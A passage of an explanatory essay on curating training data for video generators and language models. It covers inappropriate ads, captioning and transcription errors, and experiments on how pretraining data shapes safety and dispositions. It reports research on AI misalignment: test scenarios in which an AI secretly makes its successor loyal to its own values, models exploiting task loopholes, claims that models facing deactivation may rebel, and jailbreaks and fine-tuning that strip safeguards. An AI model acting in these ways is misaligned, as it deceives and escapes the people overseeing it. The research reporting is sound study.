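For *Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (2022), Liu, Tandon and colleagues played about 24,600 videos suitable for children under six and recorded the advertisements. At least one unsuitable advertisement appeared with 26.9% of the videos. About a quarter of the advertisements beside the videos were deceptive, meaning they looked suitable but led to an unsuitable web page.

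YouTube inserts these advertisements when somebody watches a video, and they can change each time the page loads, so a downloaded video normally won't contain them. Hidden advertising enters a corpus when uploaders record promotions as part of the video, like the testimonial for the powder. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of advertising but did not measure it. It is the kind that a model is most likely to learn as ordinary conversation.

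Their results also cannot show how common disturbing children's videos are, because the researchers deliberately chose channels where all ten videos they checked were suitable. Disturbing videos may look like cartoons for small children but contain violence or frightening scenes. The researchers mention an earlier dataset with about 1,500 videos aimed at young children, 30% of which had since disappeared from YouTube. Uploaders may have deleted some of these for harmless reasons, but an older corpus could still contain videos that YouTube removed to protect children. Other researchers have built detectors that combine frames with sound and the way characters move, which makes sense when the drawing style makes a disturbing video look harmless.

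Search results can make misleading material look very common. In *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions*, Jung, Juneja and Mitra (2024) searched YouTube in early 2023 for terms linked to known false claims, such as "bill gates vaccine chip", and found COVID-19 misinformation in 31.55% of the top ten results. The rate for ordinary searches should be far lower. More of the results were misleading in South Africa than in the United States, so a developer who gathers footage through search could collect a different mix depending on where its servers are.

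The figures for AI-generated video have a similar limitation. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that current models can recognize much of it, but their collection covers videos about events that fact-checkers had investigated. It leaves out most of what people mass-produce with AI to earn advertising money, such as animated stories or narrated slideshows. Their videos also date from 2017 to 2025, so detection rates could be lower for newer generators. Failing to detect AI-generated videos matters even when they aren't misleading, because Wan's developers found that a small share of AI-generated images could harm their model. A random sample of YouTube videos, like the ones McGrady and colleagues drew, would be a better starting point for measuring how common each of the three kinds of material is.

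### Whether to remove persuasion

Even with better detectors, developers would still have to decide what to remove. A sermon that warns of hell may seem manipulative to an atheist but honest to a believer. A public-health film about a dying smoker uses fear to change behaviour, and many people think it should. Whoever writes the filter's instructions has to take a position on such cases, and that position affects every model trained on the corpus. Removing too much would also leave models with a poor understanding of politics and religion, which consist partly of people trying to persuade one another.

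Training on unfiltered footage also has risks. A video generator learns from persuasive footage when to bring in the music, how long to hold a close-up, and how a trustworthy person should look and sound. Someone selling a fake cure could then use the generator to apply these techniques. The generator might even apply them when a prompt asks only for "a video about vitamins". *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 language models for 15 manipulation strategies, but only in text, and leaves tone of voice and visual cues for future work.

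One compromise is to filter by method instead of viewpoint. A developer could remove videos with hidden payments, false captions or staged "before" shots, whichever cause they serve. This is easier to defend than removing persuasion in general, since people who disagree about politics can still agree that a caption gives the wrong date. But if a detector misclassifies agitated speech as manipulative, it will remove more footage of movements whose speakers shout. A developer could check for this by comparing how often videos from opposing sides pass the filter.

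Another option is to keep manipulative material and label it, so that models learn to recognize it. Bian and colleagues took a model trained on their film and game clips and tested whether it could judge if people in 121 courtroom videos were telling the truth. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 53% for the same model without that training. The difference is only 11 videos, and courtroom testimony is very different from a health advertisement, but the result suggests that labelled examples can teach a model something that carries over to a new setting. Researchers have also tried labelling harmful text during pretraining.

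The case for labelling is stronger for video-language models than for generators. Learning the caption "paid promotion presented as a personal story" may enable a video-language model to warn viewers about similar promotions, but it also enables a generator to produce them on request. A developer could keep labelled examples in the training data for video-language models and exclude them from the data for generators. This may be possible even in a combined model like Cosmos 3, since NVIDIA assembled separate data for its two parts.

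## Machine-written captions and transcripts

A developer who wants to label manipulative footage, as researchers have tried with harmful text, has to put the label in the caption. Most captions are written by another model. When the model's caption replaces or expands the text that came with a video, developers call this recaptioning. Alibaba's team recaptioned videos for *Wan* because descriptions from web pages were often too simple to convey what a video showed. Hochlehnert and colleagues compare 19 earlier public video datasets. Twelve have machine-written captions, three use speech transcripts, and only two, both small, have captions written by people.

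### What a generator learns from a caption

A video generator can learn to connect a visual feature to a word if the caption names that feature. Otherwise, it still learns the feature, but as part of how that kind of scene usually looks.

Suppose a clip shows a tense argument. A man is shouting at a woman, who has backed up against a kitchen counter. Several captions are possible:

| Caption | What a generator could learn from it |
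|---|---|
| Two people talking in a kitchen | Ordinary conversation sometimes looks like this |
| Two people arguing in a kitchen | What an argument looks like, but not who is threatening whom |
| A man shouts at a woman, who backs away | Who does what, and how anger and fear look |
| A man in a grey shirt gestures beside a woman in green, in warm light | Clothes, colours and lighting, with the shouting as one kind of "gesture" |
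| A couple share a passionate moment | Fear is part of what passion looks like |

Only the last caption is plainly false. The first and fourth are accurate, yet they would teach a generator nothing about the word "argument".

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 clips of people speaking in kitchens, including 100 arguments. If the captioner labeled them all "talking", a generator that reproduced its training data would show an argument in one of every ten videos of people talking in a kitchen. If the captioner labeled 80 of the arguments "arguing", only 20 of the remaining 920 "talking" clips, or about 2%, would show one. The 20 it missed would probably be quiet ones, such as a threat made in a level voice, so the generator would learn to associate "arguing" with shouting.

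Captions can also strengthen a default without removing any footage. In the earlier doctor example, filtering left 30,000 clips of men and 12,000 of women. If the captioner writes "a doctor" for every man but "a female doctor" for three-quarters of the women, the plain caption "a doctor" goes with 30,000 men and 3,000 women. Men are 71% of all the doctor clips but 91% of those captioned "a doctor". A real generator would also learn something about doctors from the other 9,000 clips, so the effect should be smaller than this.

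Captions instead serve video-language models as examples of the answers they should give. A model trained on the first caption in the table would learn to describe a frightening scene as a conversation.

### Short captions and dense ones

Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote LAION-BVD's picture captions of up to 20 words. Audio Flamingo 3, a model that takes sound as input, wrote the sound captions of up to 10 words. A picture caption has enough room to describe an argument, since "a man shouts at a woman in a kitchen while she backs away" has 13 words. But the instruction was only to describe the video, without specifying which details to include. Hochlehnert and colleagues also trained separate models on the picture captions and the sound captions, so neither model would learn the shouting and the backing away as one event.

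Other developers write dense captions, which describe a clip in detail. Wan's captioner takes up to three frames a second. Alibaba trained it further to count objects, read text, describe camera movement, and name celebrities, landmarks and film characters. *Motif-Video 2B* describes a larger Qwen model that writes captions and safety tags together. The model's instructions cover the camera, the people, their actions, the setting, the lighting and any text on the screen. They forbid subjective comments on atmosphere and claims the frames don't support.

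| | LAION-BVD | Wan | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 20 words for the picture and 10 for the sound | Dense | 150 to 250 words, plus two shorter versions |
| Emotion | No specific instruction | Not among the ten features tested | Not requested, and no comments on atmosphere |
| Intent and consent | No specific instruction | Not among the ten features tested | Only what the frames support |
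| Identity | No specific instruction | Names some famous people | Asks for a description of the people |
| Speech | A description of the sound, not a transcript | Reads text on the screen | Reads text on the screen |

Motif's rules are a reasonable way to stop a captioner from making things up. But the tension in a room is a kind of atmosphere, so the rules may also remove the most important fact about an argument. Consent is even harder to caption. A man who takes a woman's arm may be helping her across the road or stopping her from leaving, and if the frames don't show which, a cautious captioner would write the same sentence for both.

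Alibaba tested its captioner on actions, events, objects, colours, counting, scenes, style, text, camera angle and camera movement. Emotion was not a separate category. An argument might come up under actions or events, but a captioner could be poor at recognizing fear and still score well overall. A developer who chose captioners by such scores would have no reason to notice this weakness.

*ProCap* (2026), a paper on correcting captions, shows how two commercial models described the same clip. ChatGPT described a news-style video of a shirtless man with soldiers standing behind him. Gemini wrote that the video was from Vice News and explained the origins of the militant group Boko Haram, and named the group's founder. Gemini's caption records what the footage is about if it is right, but if it is wrong, a model trained on it would connect a stranger's face with terrorism. ChatGPT's caption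 avoids that risk but describes the man only in general terms, even though he may be a prisoner.

### What captioners get wrong

Hochlehnert and colleagues had people check 134 captions of each kind:

| | Picture captions | Sound captions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Minor error | 18.7% | 14.9% |
| Major error | 2.2% | 6.0% |

At the same rate, about 1.2 million of the 55 million picture captions would seriously misrepresent their clips. That estimate rests on three captions, so the true number could easily be half or twice that. Most errors in the picture captions concerned actions (17, compared with seven for objects and four for scenes). This is worrying in a video corpus, because video can show actions in a way that still images cannot.

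The check measured whether captions were faithful to the clips. "Two people talking in a kitchen" would probably have passed, so the results don't show how often captions leave out something harmful or important. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, counts the two kinds of failure separately:

hallucination rate = captions with at least one invented event ÷ all captions

omission rate = captions with at least one missing event ÷ all captions

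Some captioning errors come from a model's expectations about how a story usually goes. Such a model might add a reconciliation to its caption of an argument scene because film arguments often end in one. To measure how often this happens, somebody first has to list what really happened. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) explains why this is difficult for long captions of picture and sound. When a caption mentions something that isn't in the reference description, the captioner may have invented it, or the person who wrote the reference may have missed it.

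Captioners can also get gender and ethnicity wrong, because they can only guess them from appearance. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label about 200 million pictures of people in an image dataset. Two annotators then labelled 648 of the images. The gender classifier never confused men with women in this sample, but it sometimes assigned a gender to a mostly hidden person, apparently from the clothing, where the annotators had chosen "unclear" or "mixed".

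Ethnicity was much less certain. The classifier agreed with the two people at an average kappa of 0.638, and the people agreed with each other at 0.654. They differed most over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over East Asian and Southeast Asian people. A better captioner can't fix this, because there is no agreed answer for it to learn, so any caption that includes an ethnicity presents a contestable guess as fact.

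An average error rate can hide a difference between groups, so *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the gender errors of Qwen3-VL and several other captioners separately for men and women, along with the gap between the two. A developer could run this kind of test before captioning a corpus.

*How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025) includes captions that show how much a caption depends on the captioner. One picture came with a headline about delayed films, including Disney's *Mulan*. Another shows somebody standing above a fjord.

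| Source of the text | Woman with a sword | Figure above a fjord |
|---|---|---|
| Original web page | Names Mulan | Includes "girl", apparently from a website's name |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Gives her "a Japanese katana" | "Man on a cliff" |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Gives her a "tae kwon do sword" | "Person" |
| InternVL2 76B | "A fierce warrior woman" | "A lone figure" |

The two smaller models gave a Chinese heroine a Japanese weapon and a weapon named after a Korean martial art that doesn't use swords. The largest made no such mistake, but its caption also left out her name and any connection with China. These are a few chosen examples, so they can't show how common such errors are.

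Dense captions have similar problems. In *LTX-Video*, HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025) recaptioned their video generator's entire training set with their own captioner. A sample caption of about 150 words describes the colours of "a large, colorful dragon puppet", the crowd's winter clothes and the overcast light. It mentions signs in Chinese characters, but not that the scene looks like a dragon dance, perhaps for the Lunar New Year. The caption ends by calling the scene "real-life footage", although OpenAI's Sora generated the video.

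That last error matters because a model trained on captions that label generated videos as real would learn to treat generated and real videos as the same.

### From the captions to the trained model

Brack and colleagues tested the effect of captions by varying only the captions. They continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on one million images for four passes in a fixed order. They trained some versions with the original web text and others with captions of different lengths from different models.

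Dense captions from the best captioner made the generator better at following prompts, raising its score on one test from 0.60 with the web text to 0.66. But when prompts were short, models trained only on dense captions produced bland pictures with little variety. Mixing captions of different lengths gave most of the benefit without this problem. Motif also mixes caption lengths, using long captions half the time.

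*Lens* (2026) reports the opposite for another image generator, finding that training only on dense captions works best. One reason it gives is that detailed captions resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. The two teams may therefore disagree because they expected different prompts. Short prompts matter more for a model's dispositions because they leave more for the model to fill in.

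The researchers also generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* reports that the gender ratios in the synthetic captions closely matched those in the images, while those in the web text often didn't. Likewise, the two models trained on synthetic captions produced similar gender ratios, while the one trained on web text produced clearly different ones. Since all three were trained on the same images, the text must have caused the difference.

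However, the captions did not reliably predict the direction of a model's gender bias. All three models generated more men than the model they started from, even though the web text mentioned men much less often than the synthetic captions did. For psychologists, the gender ratio was below 30% in the training images and captions but around 80% in the generated pictures, perhaps because the dataset contained few psychologists. Brack and colleagues suspect that the images, the captions and the text encoder all interact. So a developer can change a generator's defaults by rewriting captions, but can't yet be sure the change will go in the intended direction. The experiment also used still images and a small, old model, and captions of movement might have different effects.

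Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a similar comparison with CLIP, replacing the original text for images in the web dataset DataComp with short machine-written captions. With 128 million training examples, the new captions lowered the model's accuracy at naming objects from 40% to 23% but raised its score for matching pictures with descriptions from 33% to 42%. The captioner seems to have replaced specific names with general descriptions.

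An accurate caption can become wrong later in the pipeline. *i1* (2026), a paper on an open image generator, notes that if a developer crops a picture after it has been captioned, the caption may describe objects that are no longer there. Earlier researchers had suggested that this may be one reason generators produce partial objects. Cropping before captioning gave better results. The same problem should arise when video is shortened, since a caption written for a whole clip may describe a slap that comes after the few seconds used in training.

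### Speech transcripts

A transcript can supply speech that captions of the picture leave out, such as a threat spoken in a kitchen scene. Developers use transcripts as captions, as input to caption-writing models, and to search or filter a corpus. Speech recognition errors carry over into all three uses.

Those errors have been more common for some speakers than for others. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from five large American companies. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If errors were independent from word to word, a five-word phrase would be transcribed correctly about 12% of the time for Black speakers and 35% of the time for white speakers. A developer searching transcripts for that phrase would then be about three times as likely to find it when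 a white speaker had said it.

Recognizers can also invent speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of the transcripts they made with OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they described violence. The problem was worse for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, whose speech has longer pauses. Both studies tested systems that are now several years old, and newer ones may well do better. But Hochlehnert and colleagues still list Whisper among the tools that captioning pipelines use, and developers who reuse an old dataset also reuse its transcripts.

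The check of LAION-BVD's sound captions also found invented speech. Five of the 134 captions had errors about what somebody had supposedly said, although the instruction was only to describe the sounds. At that rate, several hundred thousand of the 10 million captions would have such errors. A speech model trained on them could learn to report words that aren't in the audio, which would be as serious a problem as missing real threats if the model were used to filter for them.

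Some pipelines put languages other than English and Chinese at a further disadvantage. Wan's captioner learned to read on-screen text only in English and Chinese, so its captions would probably omit a shop sign in Arabic or a subtitle in Hindi. Varimalla and colleagues suspected that poor transcription had weakened their results even for Chinese television.

### One captioner for many corpora

Qwen3-VL-30B generated Motif's captions and some of i1's. A smaller model in the same family generated LAION-BVD's picture captions, and Alibaba built Wan's captioner on a Qwen language model. Developers have good reason to use Qwen models, which are capable and free to download, but relying on the same family makes errors in one corpus likely to recur in others.

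Suppose that captioners fail to mention the argument in one of every ten clips of people arguing, and that 1,000 such clips each appear in three datasets. If a different captioner labeled each dataset and they made their mistakes independently, all three captions would be wrong for about one clip. If the same captioner labeled all three datasets, all three captions could be wrong for 100 clips. Combining the datasets would then add examples without correcting the error, and a developer who compared the captions could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

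Checks that use other models may miss these errors too. Girrbach and colleagues chose InternVL3-8B to describe the people in their dataset because GPT-5.1 picked its captions over those of three other models. They trained their classifiers on images that three models had labelled the same way. Requiring agreement removes many random mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that all three models learned from similar data. InternVL3-8B's captions were also generally positive and seldom mentioned crime. This avoids repeating the original web text's association of crime with men and with people who look Black or Middle Eastern. But if a captioner describes footage of a real assault just as positively, its caption hides the assault.

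Text corpora depend much less on captioning and transcription models. A language model trained on a memoir learns from the author's own words, such as "I was frightened of him", while a generator trained on the same author's home video learns from a captioner's interpretation of it. Millions of authors don't all make the same mistake, although individual authors can be mistaken or dishonest and some text corpora now include machine-written material.

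Text that people put beside pictures on the web falls somewhere in between. It is often noisy or irrelevant, like the headline about delayed films, but it contains names that a captioner can't get from the picture. Hochlehnert and colleagues counted how often the names of 1,000 standard object categories appeared in two sets of 300 million captions. The web text had 141 million mentions, and the machine-written captions for video frames had 21 million. The two sets described different pictures, so the captioner doesn't explain the whole gap.

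Developers can keep some of this information. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a paper on an image generator, describes a method that scores how well the original text matches each picture. When the match is moderate, the captioner receives both the picture and the text, so that it can keep the names and context while adding what is visible. For video, the title, description and transcript could serve the same purpose. Given the title "My ex, the night I called the police", a captioner could produce a more informative caption than "two people talking in a kitchen". But uploaders also write misleading titles, and a captioner that relied on them would repeat false claims in the training data as neutral description.

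## Effects on dispositions: experiments with text

Researchers measure the effects of curation by training models that differ only in their data and comparing how they behave. Brack and colleagues did this with image captions, but the most thorough experiments use text. The results from text may not carry over to video.

### Stories about AI

Pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, from novels in which machines turn on their makers to research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model could learn from this material how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has argued that real models facing deactivation may repeat the rebellions of science fiction.

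Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training, and took about 20,000 hours of computing time on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. A second stage added 50 billion tokens of longer documents, higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

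- Unfiltered. The web text stayed as it was.
- Filtered. A blocklist removed documents that discuss AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the data in the first stage and 7.9% in the second. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same.
- Misalignment upsampled. The researchers kept all the web text and added synthetic documents in which AIs act against the wishes of the people they work for. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
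- Alignment upsampled. They added the same amount of synthetic text in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, but none matched the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

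| Version | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models inclined to deceive people. It fits at least as well with a model that has no settled expectation of how an AI assistant behaves. The model that scored 9% must have learned a strong preference, because its score is so far from chance.

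### Why good examples did more than removal

Filtering cut misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples cut them by 36. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in their good documents often considers the harmful action and then decides against it, so these documents include both the temptation and the reasons for resisting it. The filtered data contains almost nothing about AIs making important decisions, so a model trained on it has to generalize from other material.

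The comparison isn't quite even, though. Each article question had about 2,800 matching documents on average, so the good examples were aimed at the test in a way the blocklist was not. The textbook results weaken this objection but don't remove it, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The blocklist also removed nearly a tenth of the data, much of which probably had little to do with misbehaving AIs, so the gain from filtering may not come only from removing bad examples.

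Bad examples had much less effect than good ones. They raised misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that did find an effect in both directions. Models exploited loopholes in their tasks more after training on documents stating that language models do this, and less after training on documents stating the opposite.

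Adding the good examples reduced capabilities somewhat. After post-training, the average score on seven standard tests was 0.45, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues call this drop minor, but scores fell by 11 points each on two of the tests, one of easy science questions and one of physical common sense. They trained each version only once, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

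They then gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Even when a prompt told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on good examples. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power, so post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

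Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without training a model from scratch. Another version saw the good examples only in an extra stage at the end, which made up about 1% of training. After post-training, this version made misaligned choices only two percentage points more often than the one that had seen good examples throughout, and it used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

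Other experiments filter training data to control what a model knows, which is a capability rather than a disposition. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology, and the strictest filter dropped any training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4% in the second. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the second stage and kept nearly half of them.

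O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same size as Tice and colleagues' on the same amount of text. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered one as the starting point for their own unfiltered model. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

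The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning), and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models were still resistant to it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a determined attacker could easily run a few thousand more steps. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

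Models trained on filtered data still answered dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, made it harder to get answers this way. No defence worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The researchers also mixed in synthetic documents full of false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents exposed the models to enough of the subject to improve their guesses, and that the false statements, written separately for each document, were too inconsistent to teach the models a coherent false account. Synthetic text could change how a model predicted an AI would act, but it did not work well for suppressing facts.

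At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, they report the change as a share of what the model knew beyond chance:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

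The drop of a third is only 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

A classifier that scores well on test documents can still make a poor filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents. But when the researchers used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filter became useless, and the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they used to compare the classifiers.

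In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is some evidence that the effect will persist in larger ones.

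### Why knowledge and disposition respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents. If a developer removes every description of a laboratory technique, the model is unlikely to reinvent it. But insulting people or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can do either even if its training data contains few examples.

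An experiment by Rathi and Radford supports a related explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical words refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. Presumably it recognized medical questions by their unfamiliar words. A model couldn't recognize toxic text this way, because toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words in hostile combinations. Filtering by document worked badly here too, and the resulting model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

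### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep harmful text and mark it. In conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023, developers mark pretraining text as good or bad according to a score for human preferences. Whoever runs the finished model then includes the "good" marker in the prompt. In models with about 100 million parameters, this produced less toxic text than correcting the model afterwards by fine-tuning. However, Chen and colleagues note that the model still learns the harmful material. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, may make the model produce it.

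Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with rewriting. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different treatments of it. After post-training that included refusals, all the models they compared rejected nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and tested them again:

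| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational texts on why the behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful text | About 8% |

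The rewritten versions kept the facts and added context. One example turns a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains the postcards to a child. The tag is a special token that the researchers scattered through harmful passages. After training, software can also use the tag to compare several continuations of an answer and drop the half that the model gives the highest probability of leading to it. Adding tags only during fine-tuning left a success rate of about 30%, so the models seem to have needed them from early in training.

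Training only on the safest text gave the worst result in the table. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The improvements further down are harder to attribute to a single cause, because most steps both added new lessons and changed how the old text was treated. The refusal conversations also closely resemble the test.

Other researchers got less encouraging results with these models. O'Brien and colleagues found that versions trained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered data, and that prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could make them behave badly. A later group found that the finished model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of that group's own models. Maini and colleagues had not found this problem in their tests.

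### When toxic text makes correction easier

Keeping harmful text may help even without labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more toxic output:

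| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's activations as it generates text, pushing them away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it when neither was corrected, but less toxic when both were, whichever correction method was used.

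Strong steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and it did more damage to the model trained on 4chan. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage: medium steering gave the 4chan model a prediction error of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 8.2, while strong steering gave the clean model an error of 2.88 and a toxicity score of 19.8. The 4chan model's advantage is smaller here than in the last row of the table, but still large.

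Li and colleagues explain this by how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it can keep separate, so a rare concept ends up overlapping with unrelated ones. Suppressing toxicity in a model trained on few examples of it therefore disturbs other concepts too. More examples give the concept a more distinct representation. In a toy network, the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of a rare pattern. In the language models, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on 4chan data.

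The benefit has limits. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. Fine-tuning on example conversations, a very common kind of post-training, benefited by less than two points. The clean text had also already been filtered, so the experiment mostly compares almost no toxic text with some. It doesn't show that a developer whose corpus already contains plenty of toxic text should add more.

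Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that after post-training, their model trained on stories of misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unfiltered data, but more than the one trained on good examples.

### Choosing between removal, labels and counterexamples

Removing text makes most sense when it contains precise, dangerous knowledge that few people need for legitimate reasons, especially if the developer plans to let people download the model, because no later safeguard is sure to stay in place. For dispositions, the evidence favours giving the model context by rewriting or labelling harmful text, or by adding examples of better behaviour. Leaving toxic text unmarked is reasonable only if the developer controls everything that happens after pretraining, since without later correction, Li and colleagues' model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one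 trained without it.

A single document can need more than one of these treatments. A developer may want to remove the techniques in a fraudster's manual but keep any account of what the fraud did to its victims, which could help a model recognise and refuse similar requests. A filter that works on individual passages could cut the instructions and leave the rest.

Developers could also keep knowledge that has both good and bad uses but confine it to one part of the network. Anthropic studied one way to do this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The developer can switch the relevant modules on or off, which might let a vetted biologist use knowledge that other users can't.

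### Early or late in training

A model's dispositions may depend on when it is trained on a text, as well as on what the text says. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

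Before post-training, the models that had read only safe text were again the least safe, though this isn't an independent confirmation because the researchers and data overlap. With ordinary text generation, introducing the safety examples after 20% or 60% of training generally worked best. When the software used the tags to steer the output, introducing them from the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tags meant. A later start also meant fewer safety examples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But the models with the most examples were not always the safest, which suggests timing has some effect of its own.

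Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found stronger evidence for starting early. They inserted comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, including all those a classifier had rated harmful. In each comment, a fictional assistant reacts in the first person to what it has read, guided by a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. The researchers trained some models on the comments throughout pretraining and others only at the end. For comparison, they trained one model on unfiltered data and another that learned nothing from the harmful documents.

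Models trained on the comments from the start followed the principles more closely and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Models trained on them only at the end improved little on either measure, although they resisted jailbreaks at least as well. Filtering out the harmful documents did not change the model's values.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples late works nearly as well. Their documents described situations much like those in their test, and late examples may be enough to change behavior in such situations. Changing how a model weighs values in unfamiliar situations may take longer. The filtering results also differ, perhaps because Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, while Minder and colleagues removed harmful text of every kind.

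### Model size, artificial tests and later training

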